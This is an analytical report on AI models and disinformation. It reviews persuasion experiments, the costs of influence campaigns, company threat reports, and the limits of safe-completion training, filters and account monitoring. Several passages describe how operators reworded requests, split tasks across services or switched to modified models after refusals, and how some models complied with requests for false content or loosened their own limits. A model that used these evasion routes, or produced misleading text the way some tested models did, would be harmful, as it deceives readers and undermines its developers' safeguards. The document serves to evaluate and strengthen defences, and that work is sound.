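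GPT-5.2's resistance does not show that OpenAI's later models resist in general. In the October 2026 experiment on social networks, GPT-5.5 explicitly refused none of the requests for posts about fabricated claims. The tasks differ, though, and people in the conspiracy experiments mostly chose well-known theories, which models seem to resist better than newly invented claims.

The Claude results show that caution on one kind of request does not carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not fail once in the November 2025 tests of health disinformation, and Claude models almost never argued for extreme positions in the February tests. But Claude Opus 4.6 argued for conspiracy theories more reliably than any of the other three models here, and it raised belief the most.

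### Do falsehoods persuade better than facts?

Among the three models that complied, those that made fewer false claims were more persuasive. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways, but the ranking gives no reason to think that inventing more evidence makes text more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied the question on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models that were trying to persuade them. The researchers gave the models eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the other person's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive.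 Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

The models supplied more facts, but a smaller share of them were accurate. When GPT-4o (the March 2025 version) followed the facts-and-evidence strategy, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that was accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another.

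Some changes to the models had a similar effect. The table shows differences in percentage points, and those marked with an asterisk could be due to chance.

| What changed | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama 3.1, always sending the reply that another model predicted would persuade best | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1, further training on persuasive conversations | +0.3* | +4.9 |
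| Llama 3.1 405B, told to fabricate information | −0.7* | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that the errors are a side effect of producing many claims quickly, not the reason people are persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues lean toward this reading, and found that inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. But the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment barely tested the effect of heavy fabrication.

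The truth constraint seems to suggest the opposite, since it reduced GPT-4o's effect by about a third even when the model complied. The difference may be due to the topics. Most political issues have plenty of accurate evidence on both sides, so a model arguing about taxes loses little persuasiveness by staying truthful. Far less accurate evidence supports the claim that the Moon landing was a hoax, so a model that may not invent evidence will run short of it.

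On their own, readers do not seem to find false arguments much less persuasive than true ones. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss science and logic questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for either the right or the wrong answer. On the last question, where the model always disagreed with the student, it persuaded students to switch 82 percent of the time when its answer was false and 76 percent when it was true, a difference that could be due to chance. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose the questions students were least sure about. About 40 percent of students would have been expected to switch anyway.

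Students learned to distrust a model that was always wrong, but only if the researchers told them the correct answer after each conversation. Across the paper's experiments, students who got this feedback followed a consistently wrong model 21 percent of the time and a consistently right one 67 percent. Without feedback, they followed the wrong model 48 percent of the time and the right one 38 percent. People reading about a distant war or a secret plot rarely get such feedback. Even the students who noticed that the model was often wrong could not tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

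### How much carries over to ordinary readers

Costello and colleagues chose undecided people so that they could assign anyone to either side of the argument. Their results therefore do not show whether a model could persuade a skeptic or strengthen a believer's conviction. Evidence from other studies is mixed. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who were surer of their answer were harder to move, and across the paper's experiments a true answer had an advantage over a false one only when people were very confident. But in the British study, people who initially disagreed with a position moved further toward it than the average participant (15.2 points, compared with 9.4). Political opinions may be easier to change than beliefs about facts.

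The conspiracy experiments also lacked a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Some people might have changed their ratings just from thinking about the theory for ten minutes, which makes the size of each effect less certain. This cannot explain the main result, because the two sides of the argument moved people in opposite directions, leaving them about 25 points apart.

Most of the misleading text in tests of safety tuning consists of articles and posts, where readers can't raise doubts and get a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52 percent. The messages still moved opinions by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds as much as the conversations did.

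In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) gave 835 Americans texts on ten political issues. GPT-4's texts, though tailored to each reader, changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did. A small Llama model was more persuasive after training on persuasive arguments than after training on conspiracy websites alone. Each group had only about 167 people, so the study could have missed a small effect of GPT-4's texts.

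The propaganda articles of 2021 were far more persuasive than either, although they too were static and came from a much weaker model. Perhaps this is because few Americans had an opinion about who abroad was paying for the border wall, whereas most have one about fossil fuels or the Supreme Court. If so, misleading articles change beliefs most when they concern facts that readers have never thought about. Models also seem least likely to recognize falsehoods about such facts and refuse to write them.

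Tailoring the text to the reader may add less persuasion than the studies of reader profiles suggest. Giving the models personal information about the participant raised persuasion by an average of 0.4 points in the British study, and by less than 1 point with every method Hackenburg and colleagues tried. So a profile that makes a model slightly more willing to write a false article may make the article only slightly more convincing.

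Participants in these studies may have paid more attention than ordinary readers would, since all had agreed to take part and most received payment or course credit. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best may also be the hardest to get people to have outside a survey. But participants also had more warning than an ordinary reader. The consent form in the conspiracy experiments mentioned that information might be inaccurate, and Jones and colleagues told students that their advisor might be wrong. Stronger warnings may have more effect. In September 2026, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* tested a short notice that chatbots can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and a more specific one that also revealed which side the model was arguing for.

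Costello and colleagues measured belief immediately after the conversation and then corrected it, so they could not observe whether any change would have lasted. In the British study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the same share applied to conspiracy theories, a 12-point increase would shrink to 4 or 5 points.

**Corrections.** Everyone who had talked to a misleading model then learned that it might have lied. In a second conversation, GPT-4o rebutted the model's false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 17.7 points, to below its starting level. The second and fourth experiments had similar results, so the new beliefs were not hard to undo.

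This correction came within minutes, after the researchers had already admitted the deception, from a model that had the whole earlier conversation and the instructions behind it. Few people who read disinformation get a correction like that. A correction that works by listing false claims should also be less effective against paltering, where most of the claims are true.

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. The posts were not published. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favor fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2.

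The misleading conversations had much less effect on posting, even though they had changed beliefs by a similar amount. The share of people who would post in favor of the theory rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of the increases was statistically significant. People may hesitate to publicly repeat something that could make them look foolish, even if they now half believe it.

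According to the July revision, the accurate conversations affected posting 28 times as much as the misleading ones. That figure includes GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories when told to support them. Among conversations in which the models complied, the ratio was about three. With only about 160 people for each model and side, an increase of 8 or 9 points could be real and still not be statistically significant, so the experiment does not rule out that a persuasive model would lead some people to spread the theory themselves.

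## Do people running influence campaigns need these prompts?

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) lists four things a covert propaganda campaign needs if it uses a language model: a suitable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an effect on readers. A model's refusal to write misleading text interferes only with access to that model. How much this hinders a campaign depends on what the writing costs and what else could do it.

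### The price of a refusal

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated these costs for operators who need short social media posts in bulk. A person who earns *w* dollars an hour and writes *L* posts an hour costs *w* ÷ *L* per post. With a language model, the same person prompts the model and checks its drafts:

cost per usable post = (*w* ÷ (*α* × *L*) + *IC*) ÷ *p*

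Here *α* is how many times faster a person can produce and check a draft than write a post, *IC* is the computing cost of a draft, and *p* is the share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after light editing. A refusal counts as an unusable draft, so safety tuning lowers *p*.

Musser took wages ($1.41 to $9.53 an hour) and output (5 to 25 posts an hour) from job advertisements and press reports about Russian propaganda firms. The range for *α*, 2 to 10, comes from studies of programmers who use AI, and the computing cost is based on 2023 prices. At the midpoints of these ranges, a post written by hand costs about 36 cents and a draft from a model about 7 cents, so the model is cheaper if at least 19 percent of its drafts are usable. Across Musser's 10,000 random combinations of values, this threshold averages 25 percent and ranges from 12 to 51 percent.

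Suppose that 75 percent of the drafts from a company's model are usable, and 70 percent of those from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A usable post costs 9.4 cents with the first and 10.1 cents with the second. The company can raise the operator's cost by making its model refuse more often or by closing the operator's accounts, but the operator will switch once the open-weight model is cheaper. The company can therefore add at most 0.7 cents to the cost of a post, or about 7 percent, which comes to roughly $67,000 over ten million posts. Without an open-weight model, the operator would have to go back to writing by hand, and the company could add up to 27 cents a post, or $2.7 million over the same ten million posts.

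Musser's own figure for the case with an open-weight model is much higher, $740,000, but the paper's equations don't support it. Averaging over the full ranges instead of using the midpoints raises the result only to about $96,000. The paper also gives a maximum of under $250,000 for a case where the open-weight model lags further behind, which should make switching more expensive.

The same formula roughly estimates how much newer models' refusals would cost a campaign. The table sets *p* to the compliance rates from Quelle and colleagues' July 2026 test of posts promoting state propaganda and uses Musser's midpoints for everything else.

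| Source of the post | Share usable | Cost per usable post |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | – | $0.36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2% | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | $0.16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.7% | $0.11 |
| Ministral 14B | 90.7% | $0.08 |

On these figures, Claude Opus 5 refuses or weakens so many posts that paying a person to write them would be cheaper. The formula probably overstates the cost of using the model, because it assumes that a refusal takes as long to check as a real draft, when a person can spot a refusal in a second. But it also assumes that retrying will eventually work. If a model always refuses to write a particular claim, the operator needs a different wording or a different model.

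Musser's model covers only the cost of writing. Running a large network of fake accounts often costs more, so a 7 percent increase in the price of text would raise the cost of a campaign by a smaller percentage. The model also leaves out the quality of the text. Operators may value fluent text in a language they speak badly more than the savings.

### What operators asked for

AI companies publish accounts of the campaigns they find on their services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, describes nine influence operations from a period ending in August 2026. OpenAI described others in 2026 in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August).

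Both companies rate each campaign's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (a single community on a single platform) to 6. Category 4 includes campaigns whose material gets into mainstream media. The table covers eleven cases.

| Campaign | Main requests | After a refusal | Reach | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts, staff contracts | Reworded | 4 | Anthropic |
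| Election platform in Malaysia | Software, rewritten news, false dossiers | Reworded | 2 | Anthropic |
| French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | No refusal reported | 2 | Anthropic |
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | No refusal reported | 1 | Anthropic |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Headlines, invented stories | No refusal reported | 3 | Anthropic |
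| Chinese campaign against Japan's Sanae Takaichi | A campaign plan, edited status reports | Went ahead without ChatGPT | Not rated | OpenAI |
| Russian Rybar network | Translations, batches of comments | No refusal reported | 3 | OpenAI |
| Defense of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Translations, short articles, comments | No refusal reported | 4 | OpenAI |
| Pro-Russian articles in Africa | Articles, posts | No refusal reported | 4 | OpenAI |
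| Chinese posts on US data centers and tariffs | Comments, cartoons, edited reports | Next step not reported | 1 | OpenAI |
| Fake think tank promoted from Russia | Promotional posts, replies | No refusal reported | 3 | OpenAI |

Most of these requests resemble ordinary press office or marketing work. The Kenyan operator supplied the talking points and hashtags, asked for exactly 50 posts at a time, and used the same template to advertise shops. In another of Anthropic's cases, people producing material for Russian state media had Claude translate stories and write headlines and screen captions. The French agency had Claude rewrite real news with a political slant, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences.

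In several cases, the deception was mainly about who seemed to be speaking. The Chinese operators who wrote about data centers blamed them for higher electricity bills and posted their comments with links to genuine news stories. An American could have made the same argument honestly, but these accounts only pretended to belong to Americans. A model that looks for false claims would have little reason to refuse such a request. The operators of the fake think tank needed even less from ChatGPT. They used it for posts promoting the think tank's website, where 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked were copies of other people's work.

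Two of the operators in the table reworded requests after refusals. In Malaysia, Claude identified a document as material for political defamation, and the operator negotiated milder wording and went on building the platform. In the Central African Republic, Claude objected to political bias in a system for scoring radio staff, so the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scores. Claude also refused to name real people as militants in a text meant to provoke the security forces into action. The operator switched to claims from anonymous sources, so the refusal at least kept the names out of that text.

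These changes are more like the plainer descriptions that raised compliance in the false news tests than like a role or a story. Some operators in Anthropic's report did give Claude a role. People linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK told it that it was now a particular real activist, had it copy his style from about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. An operator working for officials of the United Arab Emirates ran it under a persona called "Deadshot" over hundreds of sessions and openly stated the goal of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood in its standing instructions. The MEK-linked operators used the activist's role to deceive his contacts, and Anthropic does not report that either role was needed to avoid refusals. Google's summary of its November 2025 threat report describes people posing as students or researchers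 to get past its safeguards, but does not link this to influence campaigns in particular.

Operators more often used special wording to hide where a text came from. They asked for posts without the dashes that readers associate with AI, text in the style of a human journalist, or English without traces of Russian. One operator producing material for Russian state media told Claude to remove its warnings that claims were unverified and present everything as confirmed. An article with its disclaimer removed in this way would count as full compliance by Leite and colleagues' definition.

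### Who reads the posts

Few of these campaigns found a large audience, and those that did usually relied on an outlet that already had one. The station in the Central African Republic broadcast its material daily on FM radio. Established news sites published the articles about Africa under the name of an expert who doesn't seem to exist, while the campaign's own Facebook pages had few followers.

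An operator in the Rybar network generated seven posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The posts were not identical, but their wording is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

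However, the companies' evidence has gaps. Each company sees only what happens on its own service, and Anthropic notes that it can't directly observe a campaign after the material is published. Anthropic also selected its most notable cases rather than typical ones. Operators with convincing cover stories would be harder to detect, which may partly explain why such stories are scarce in these reports. The companies also have a reason to publicize refusals, because refusals make their safeguards look effective.

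### Refused, then done elsewhere

The campaign against Takaichi is the clearest published case of an operator continuing after a model refused to help. In mid-October 2025, shortly before she became Japan's prime minister, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit her, and the model refused. In late October, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was evidently the same campaign. OpenAI then found matching hashtags and images online that did not appear to come from its models.

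The user had asked for planning advice but already had a six-part outline, so the refusal may not have hindered the campaign much. It is also unclear whether the user got help from another AI model instead. The user's reports mentioned locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models, but OpenAI could not confirm that they were used. The campaign attracted almost no attention. None of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views, and the campaign's most viewed image on the art site Pixiv had 108. According to the same user, the unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them got more than 300 shares or comments.

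A Russian network called CopyCop reached far more people, apparently using models it ran itself. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by Recorded Future, attributes more than 300 fake websites created that year to the network. Recorded Future, a security company that sells tools for tracking such networks, believes CopyCop runs small Llama 3 models on its own servers, in versions that other people had modified to remove their refusals. The evidence includes a script shown in a television interview and stray chatbot remarks in published articles.

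Those remarks also show a drawback of switching. Modifying a model to stop it refusing can make it worse at following instructions, and some CopyCop articles contained the model's confused replies instead of news. But sympathetic influencers spread the network's stories, which regularly reached categories 3 and 4, as far as any campaign in the table got with Claude or ChatGPT.

Refusals may not have been the main reason for the switch. Recorded Future identifies John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow, as the network's likely operator. In January 2025 he complained that existing models had a Western bias and were not good at promoting Russian news.

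Open-weight models have political leanings too. In *How Far Will They Go?*, Ruiz, Serbina and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 of them to find the range of opinions each would reliably express on controversial topics. They chose models that run locally because these suit operators who want privacy. The models were generally more willing to write left-leaning posts than right-leaning ones, and their ranges varied considerably with their region of origin. Simple rewording widened the range, but how well it worked depended heavily on the model family. An operator who moves to an open-weight model may therefore still need special wording or have to try several models. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash rarely agreed to promote criticism of China in Quelle and colleagues' test.

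The study measured opinions, which need not be false. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a report for NATO's strategic communications center in Riga, measured how often eight models produced misinformation when given prompts designed to get past their safeguards. Claude 4 Sonnet did so least often, about 6 percent of the time, and an open-weight model without its safety training did so most often, at 80 percent. Two models with their safety training intact came close to that, DeepSeek-R1 at 74 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is not open-weight, at 71 percent.

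For other harmful content, the modified model's rate was 74.5 percent, compared with 30.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.5 percent for Gemini. This suggests that people who want misinformation gain less from removing a model's safeguards than people who want other harmful material, though the modified model may differ from the others in more than its safety training. Claude's low rate also depends on the prompts, since the same model complied with 76 percent of the framed requests for false news in Kaneko and colleagues' test.

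Despite these alternatives, many operators keep using the big American services. The people behind the data center and tariff posts could have run Chinese models locally, but they used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China. OpenAI could not determine why. Musser suggested in 2023 that propagandists might choose whatever is easiest to adopt, even when a downloaded model would be cheaper. Refusals have more effect on operators like these. For example, when the group behind the data center posts asked for insults aimed at the Chinese dissident Li Ying, ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him.

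## What do developers do about it, and how well does it hold?

OpenAI switched to safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. This method scores the reply instead of judging the user's intent. Under the older method, a small change of wording could determine whether the model answered or refused. For example, Yuan and colleagues report that o3, an earlier model, fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks but refused a blunter request for the same figures.

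### Safe-completion training

The model first imitates example replies of three types: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows. Two reward models read the prompt and the model's final reply, and each gives a score from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two scores:

*r* = *h* × *s*

The safety score, *s*, is 1 for a reply that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between for a borderline reply. The helpfulness score, *h*, is high if the reply does what the user asked or helps in another way, such as by explaining a refusal and suggesting something useful.

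The table applies the formula to a request for an article claiming that a town's clean tap water is poisonous. The scores are hypothetical.

| Reply | *h* | *s* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| False article that the safety model recognizes as a violation | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One-line refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Article that only hints the water may be unsafe | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Refusal that offers an accurate article about the tests | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
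| False article that the safety model takes for a true one | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A model trained on these scores would learn to refuse helpfully, as OpenAI intends. But the article full of hints scores higher than the one-line refusal, and a false story that the reward models don't detect scores highest. They can detect a false story only if they have learned the relevant facts or the prompt reveals that it is false.

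To test the method, Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety tuning. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and collected four replies to each. The safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about as safe as the refusal-trained version on harmless and openly malicious prompts. GPT-5 Thinking scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points higher on malicious ones, but these two models differ in much more than their safety tuning.

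Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared replies to 2,000 of the prompts, mostly about illegal behavior.

| Model | Replies rated safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Test model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Helpfulness improved greatly, with a modest gain in safety. The remaining failures were also milder. The harm was moderate or high in 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies to prompts about dangerous biology, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

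The paper's other measure of helpfulness, which a model scores from 1 to 4, is less convincing. The average for safe replies to malicious prompts rose by more than one point. But a bare refusal gets the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice gets a higher one, so training that rewards such advice was almost certain to raise the result.

### Can a model soften a falsehood?

The published results that are broken down by type of harm cover illegal activity, sexual content, hate speech and sensitive information, but not misinformation. They may not apply to misinformation, because leaving out detail doesn't reduce every kind of harm equally. Weapon instructions become less dangerous with less detail, and a general account of the chemistry may still satisfy a student. But the harm in a false article lies mostly in its main claim, which a model can drop, weaken or correct but can't make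 safe just by giving less detail.

Weakening the claim can spoil the text for a legitimate user without stopping someone who wants to mislead. A novelist who needs a convincing newspaper clipping can't use one that includes a correction halfway through. But the seller of bottled water might be content with an article saying that residents still have questions about the water. Every sentence in such an article could be true, so a safety model that checks for false sentences might give it the highest score.

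The evidence from OpenAI's models is mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol often removed the harmful part of the propaganda it wrote, and GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy theories it was told to support, so a propagandist would have gained little. But GPT-5, the first model with this training, wrote most of the false news that Kaneko and colleagues asked for in framed requests.

The model should still refuse when a user openly states a harmful purpose, but few propagandists would state one.

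### What the developers' own tests show

OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), includes a test of known bypass methods. One group of prompts covers abuse, disinformation and hate together. GPT-5 Thinking avoided unsafe replies to 99.9 percent of these prompts, and o3 to 99.5 percent. The faster version of GPT-5 scored 97.8 percent, slightly below the 98.1 percent of its predecessor, GPT-4o. These figures show no sign that safe-completion training made much difference to disinformation, although the scores were already too high to leave room for a large improvement.

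Anthropic tests election misuse separately. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes a test with 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 percent, about one mistake. In simulated conversations that imitated an influence operation step by step, the scores fell to 94 percent for Opus and 90 percent for Sonnet.

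Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has later results on the same 600 requests and on a newer set of long conversations about elections. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. The percentages in the first three columns of results come from the API without a system prompt.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Legitimate requests refused | Long conversations handled appropriately | Long conversations on Claude.ai |
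|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | 99.67 | 0 | 90 | 88 |
| Opus 5 | 100 | 0.17 | 91 | 91 |
| Sonnet 5 | 100 | 0 | 91 | 87 |
| Fable 5 | 100 | 0 | 88 | 93 |
| Mythos 5 | 100 | 0 | 93 | – |

The figures for long conversations have margins of error of 4 to 6 points, so they don't establish a ranking. They also don't show that the Claude.ai system prompt helps with elections, although it clearly helped with several other kinds of harm. The figures can't be compared directly with the April scores, which came from different conversations.

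These models now easily handle a single request that breaks the rules, but long conversations are harder for them. If each conversation had an independent 10 percent chance of failure, someone who started seven would have about an even chance of at least one failure. Anthropic reports that its reviewers saw the new model help before it knew what the user wanted, and sometimes relax a limit it had already set. Deeper tuning, which trains a model to refuse partway through a harmful reply, might help with the second problem, but published tests of it mostly cover single replies.

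Newer models are not always more resistant. The reviewers also found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing to speak as a violent extremist if the user called this an academic or historical exercise. Claude Opus 5 had shown a similar weakness to fiction and roleplay framings. In a separate honesty test, Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that asked it to assert things it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low.

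Anthropic has also made its test of influence operations harder. It now has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. In many of them, the simulated user asks for ordinary work, such as debugging code, sorting posts or editing text, and reveals the deception gradually. Partial help counts as a failure. In one conversation, Mythos 5.1 helped with the messages for a social media campaign but declined to produce the posting schedule and account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, Opus 5.5 did worse on influence operations than Opus 5.

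### Why outside tests give worse results

OpenAI's scores were 98 percent or more, but Kaneko and colleagues got false news from GPT-5 with three-quarters of their framed requests. Part of the gap comes from the choice of requests. OpenAI combined known bypass methods with requests from its standard safety test, which it says recent models pass almost perfectly. Kaneko and colleagues wrote new requests around real news stories.

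The two tests also measure different things. OpenAI's grading model checks whether a reply breaks OpenAI's policy, whereas Kaneko and colleagues counted every reply that was not a refusal. An invented story about a struggling rugby team might count as a success in their test without breaking OpenAI's policy. A high score in a developer's test means the model usually follows the developer's rules, which may permit a good deal of misleading text.

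Anthropic's results need the same careful reading. Claude Opus 5 handled all 300 harmful election requests safely, but in Quelle and colleagues' test it wrote posts promoting state propaganda at full strength in 13.2 percent of cases. The prompts in that test stated no purpose and covered many subjects besides elections. Claude Opus 4.6 argued for conspiracy theories in 97 percent of conversations, a task that Anthropic's election rules do not cover.

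The simulated users may also be easier to resist than real ones. In the September tests, Claude Opus 4.6 played the user, following a description of the person's aims and tactics written by Anthropic's policy experts. A determined person can switch to tactics the description doesn't cover. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that journalists at the news site Transformer got Opus 4.6 to draft an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting, after a long conversation. This is one success with no count of failed attempts, so it shows that the safeguards could fail on a clear violation but not how often.

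Developers can see how people use their models more fully than outside researchers can. Anthropic based its election requests on how people really talk to Claude, so they may resemble everyday misuse better than a researcher's guesses do. Outside researchers add a definition of failure that the developer did not choose.

### Filters and account monitoring

A developer can also screen prompts, screen replies or monitor an account's activity over time. Each method gives the developer different evidence.

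| Protection | Can detect | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Familiar bypass wording, a stated bad purpose | A plain request with no stated purpose |
| Output filter | Well-known falsehoods | New or local falsehoods, misleading selections of true facts |
| Account monitoring | Bulk requests, linked accounts, repeated rewording | Work done on other services or with a downloaded model |

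**Input filters.** Hussain, Zhao and Vincent (2025), in *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs*, looked for differences in wording that an input filter could use. They had GPT-3.5 write 109 prompts to get false health claims from chat models. The prompts worked 89.0 percent of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, 85.9 percent on GPT-3.5 and 80.7 percent on Gemini 2.0 Flash, all available in late 2024. These rates are high partly because the researchers kept only prompts that had already worked once on GPT-3.5, though about one attempt in seven failed when they tried those prompts on it again.

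The researchers then compared 96 of the prompts with 96 messages on the same health topics that real people had sent to ChatGPT. The real users tended to ask for help, while the bypass prompts argued a case, appealed to authority and pressed the model to confirm a claim. The bypass prompts also had a more varied vocabulary, with a ratio of different words to total words of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for the real messages. But that ratio normally falls as a text gets longer, and the bypass prompts were shorter, so length may explain some of the difference. Because GPT-3.5 wrote all of the bypass prompts, a filter trained on them might learn to recognize that model's style.

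Even a filter that worked well on these samples would perform poorly on real traffic, because honest requests vastly outnumber requests for disinformation. If one prompt in a thousand came from someone seeking disinformation, a filter that caught 90 percent of those and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would flag 900 prompts correctly and 9,990 wrongly out of every million. About 92 percent of its flags would be wrong. A company could use the flags to decide which conversations to examine more closely, but if it blocked every flagged prompt, most of the prompts it blocked would be honest.

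An input filter would also do little about plain requests like those in Quelle and colleagues' test, because they contain no role or argument for it to detect.

**Output filters.** A filter that reads the reply has more information than one that reads only the prompt, but it has to judge whether the text is false. Hussain and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash label 2,476 Reddit posts, mostly about health. It flagged 160 as misinformation, and the researchers judged 20 of those labels (12.5 percent) to be wrong. Some of the wrongly flagged posts were sarcastic, and others described the writer's own experience with a medicine without recommending it. In a sample that people also labeled, the misinformation that Gemini missed included claims about particular individuals and local budgets, which it may have lacked the information to check.

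Web access should help with such claims, though checking facts is still difficult. When OpenAI had a model with web access grade the accuracy of GPT-5's statements, the model and human reviewers agreed on 75 percent of claims. Where they disagreed, OpenAI's researchers thought the model had usually found errors the people had missed. But if someone invents a story about a small town today, there may be nothing online that contradicts it.

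The strictest filters target dangers other than misleading text. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) names cybersecurity and biology as the areas where its newest general model has strong added safeguards. On the previous version, a filter that detected a risky request in these areas could pass it to an older model to answer. Anthropic accepts that its cybersecurity filters block some harmless work, because missing a harmful request could do serious damage. That choice would be much harder to defend for political writing, where the filters would block some ordinary opinions and one more false post usually does little harm.

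**Account monitoring.** Besides its automated classifiers, Anthropic has a team that investigates coordinated abuse, such as several accounts using the same template to request posts every morning. This works better than filters against misleading text because it doesn't depend on whether any one post is false.

Investigating and closing accounts has two limits. Investigators usually act after the model has written the text, and closing an account does not remove posts already online. An operator can also divide the work between services. Outside testers tried a similar approach in cybersecurity, giving Fable 5.1 harmless-looking parts of a task without revealing the goal. Six of ten sessions produced nothing that worked, and in the other four a weaker model had to supply the missing steps. Propaganda would probably be easier to divide up, because a weaker model can write a usable post without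 help.

### The cost of stricter rules

Developers could make all of these protections stricter, but that would hinder people who have good reasons to ask for false or one-sided text, such as satirists, novelists, debate coaches and researchers who build detectors.

By the usual measure, models now rarely refuse sensitive requests that deserve an answer. Anthropic tests its models on such requests in seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them through the API and 0.34 percent on Claude.ai, where Sonnet 5 had refused 1.54 percent. On a separate set of political prompts, refusals through the API fell from 5.1 percent for Mythos 5 to 2.1 percent for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 also treated opposing political views more evenly, mainly because it was fairer with humorous stories that argue a position and requests to persuade the user of one, which are close to satire and debate practice. The falling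 share of non-responses in NewsGuard's audits suggests that other companies' chatbots also refuse less often.

But a refusal rate does not count answers that a model has softened until they are useless. In one of Anthropic's election tests, a user asked for a scene for a novel in which someone makes a deceptive phone call about polling places. Mythos 5.1 wrote the scene but left out the words of the call, explaining that they would work just as well outside the novel. Anthropic presents this as good handling of an ambiguous request, and the reasoning is sound, since a real caller could have read the script aloud. A novelist who had no plan to deceive voters would still have received a scene without its most important part, and the answer would not have counted as a refusal.

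Safe-completion training makes such answers more common by design, so a falling refusal rate may partly reflect honest users getting unhelpful answers instead of refusals. A better measure would be whether those users got text they could use. Quelle and colleagues' test with harmless true claims came close to measuring this.

The same softening can fail in the opposite direction. In another of Anthropic's conversations, a user repeatedly asked for a list of campaign supporters with invented identities. Mythos 5.1 kept declining, but in doing so described in prose how to compile one.

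A stricter rule would be hard to write. A rule that stopped people from posing as debate coaches to get examples of deflection, for instance, would also turn away real coaches.

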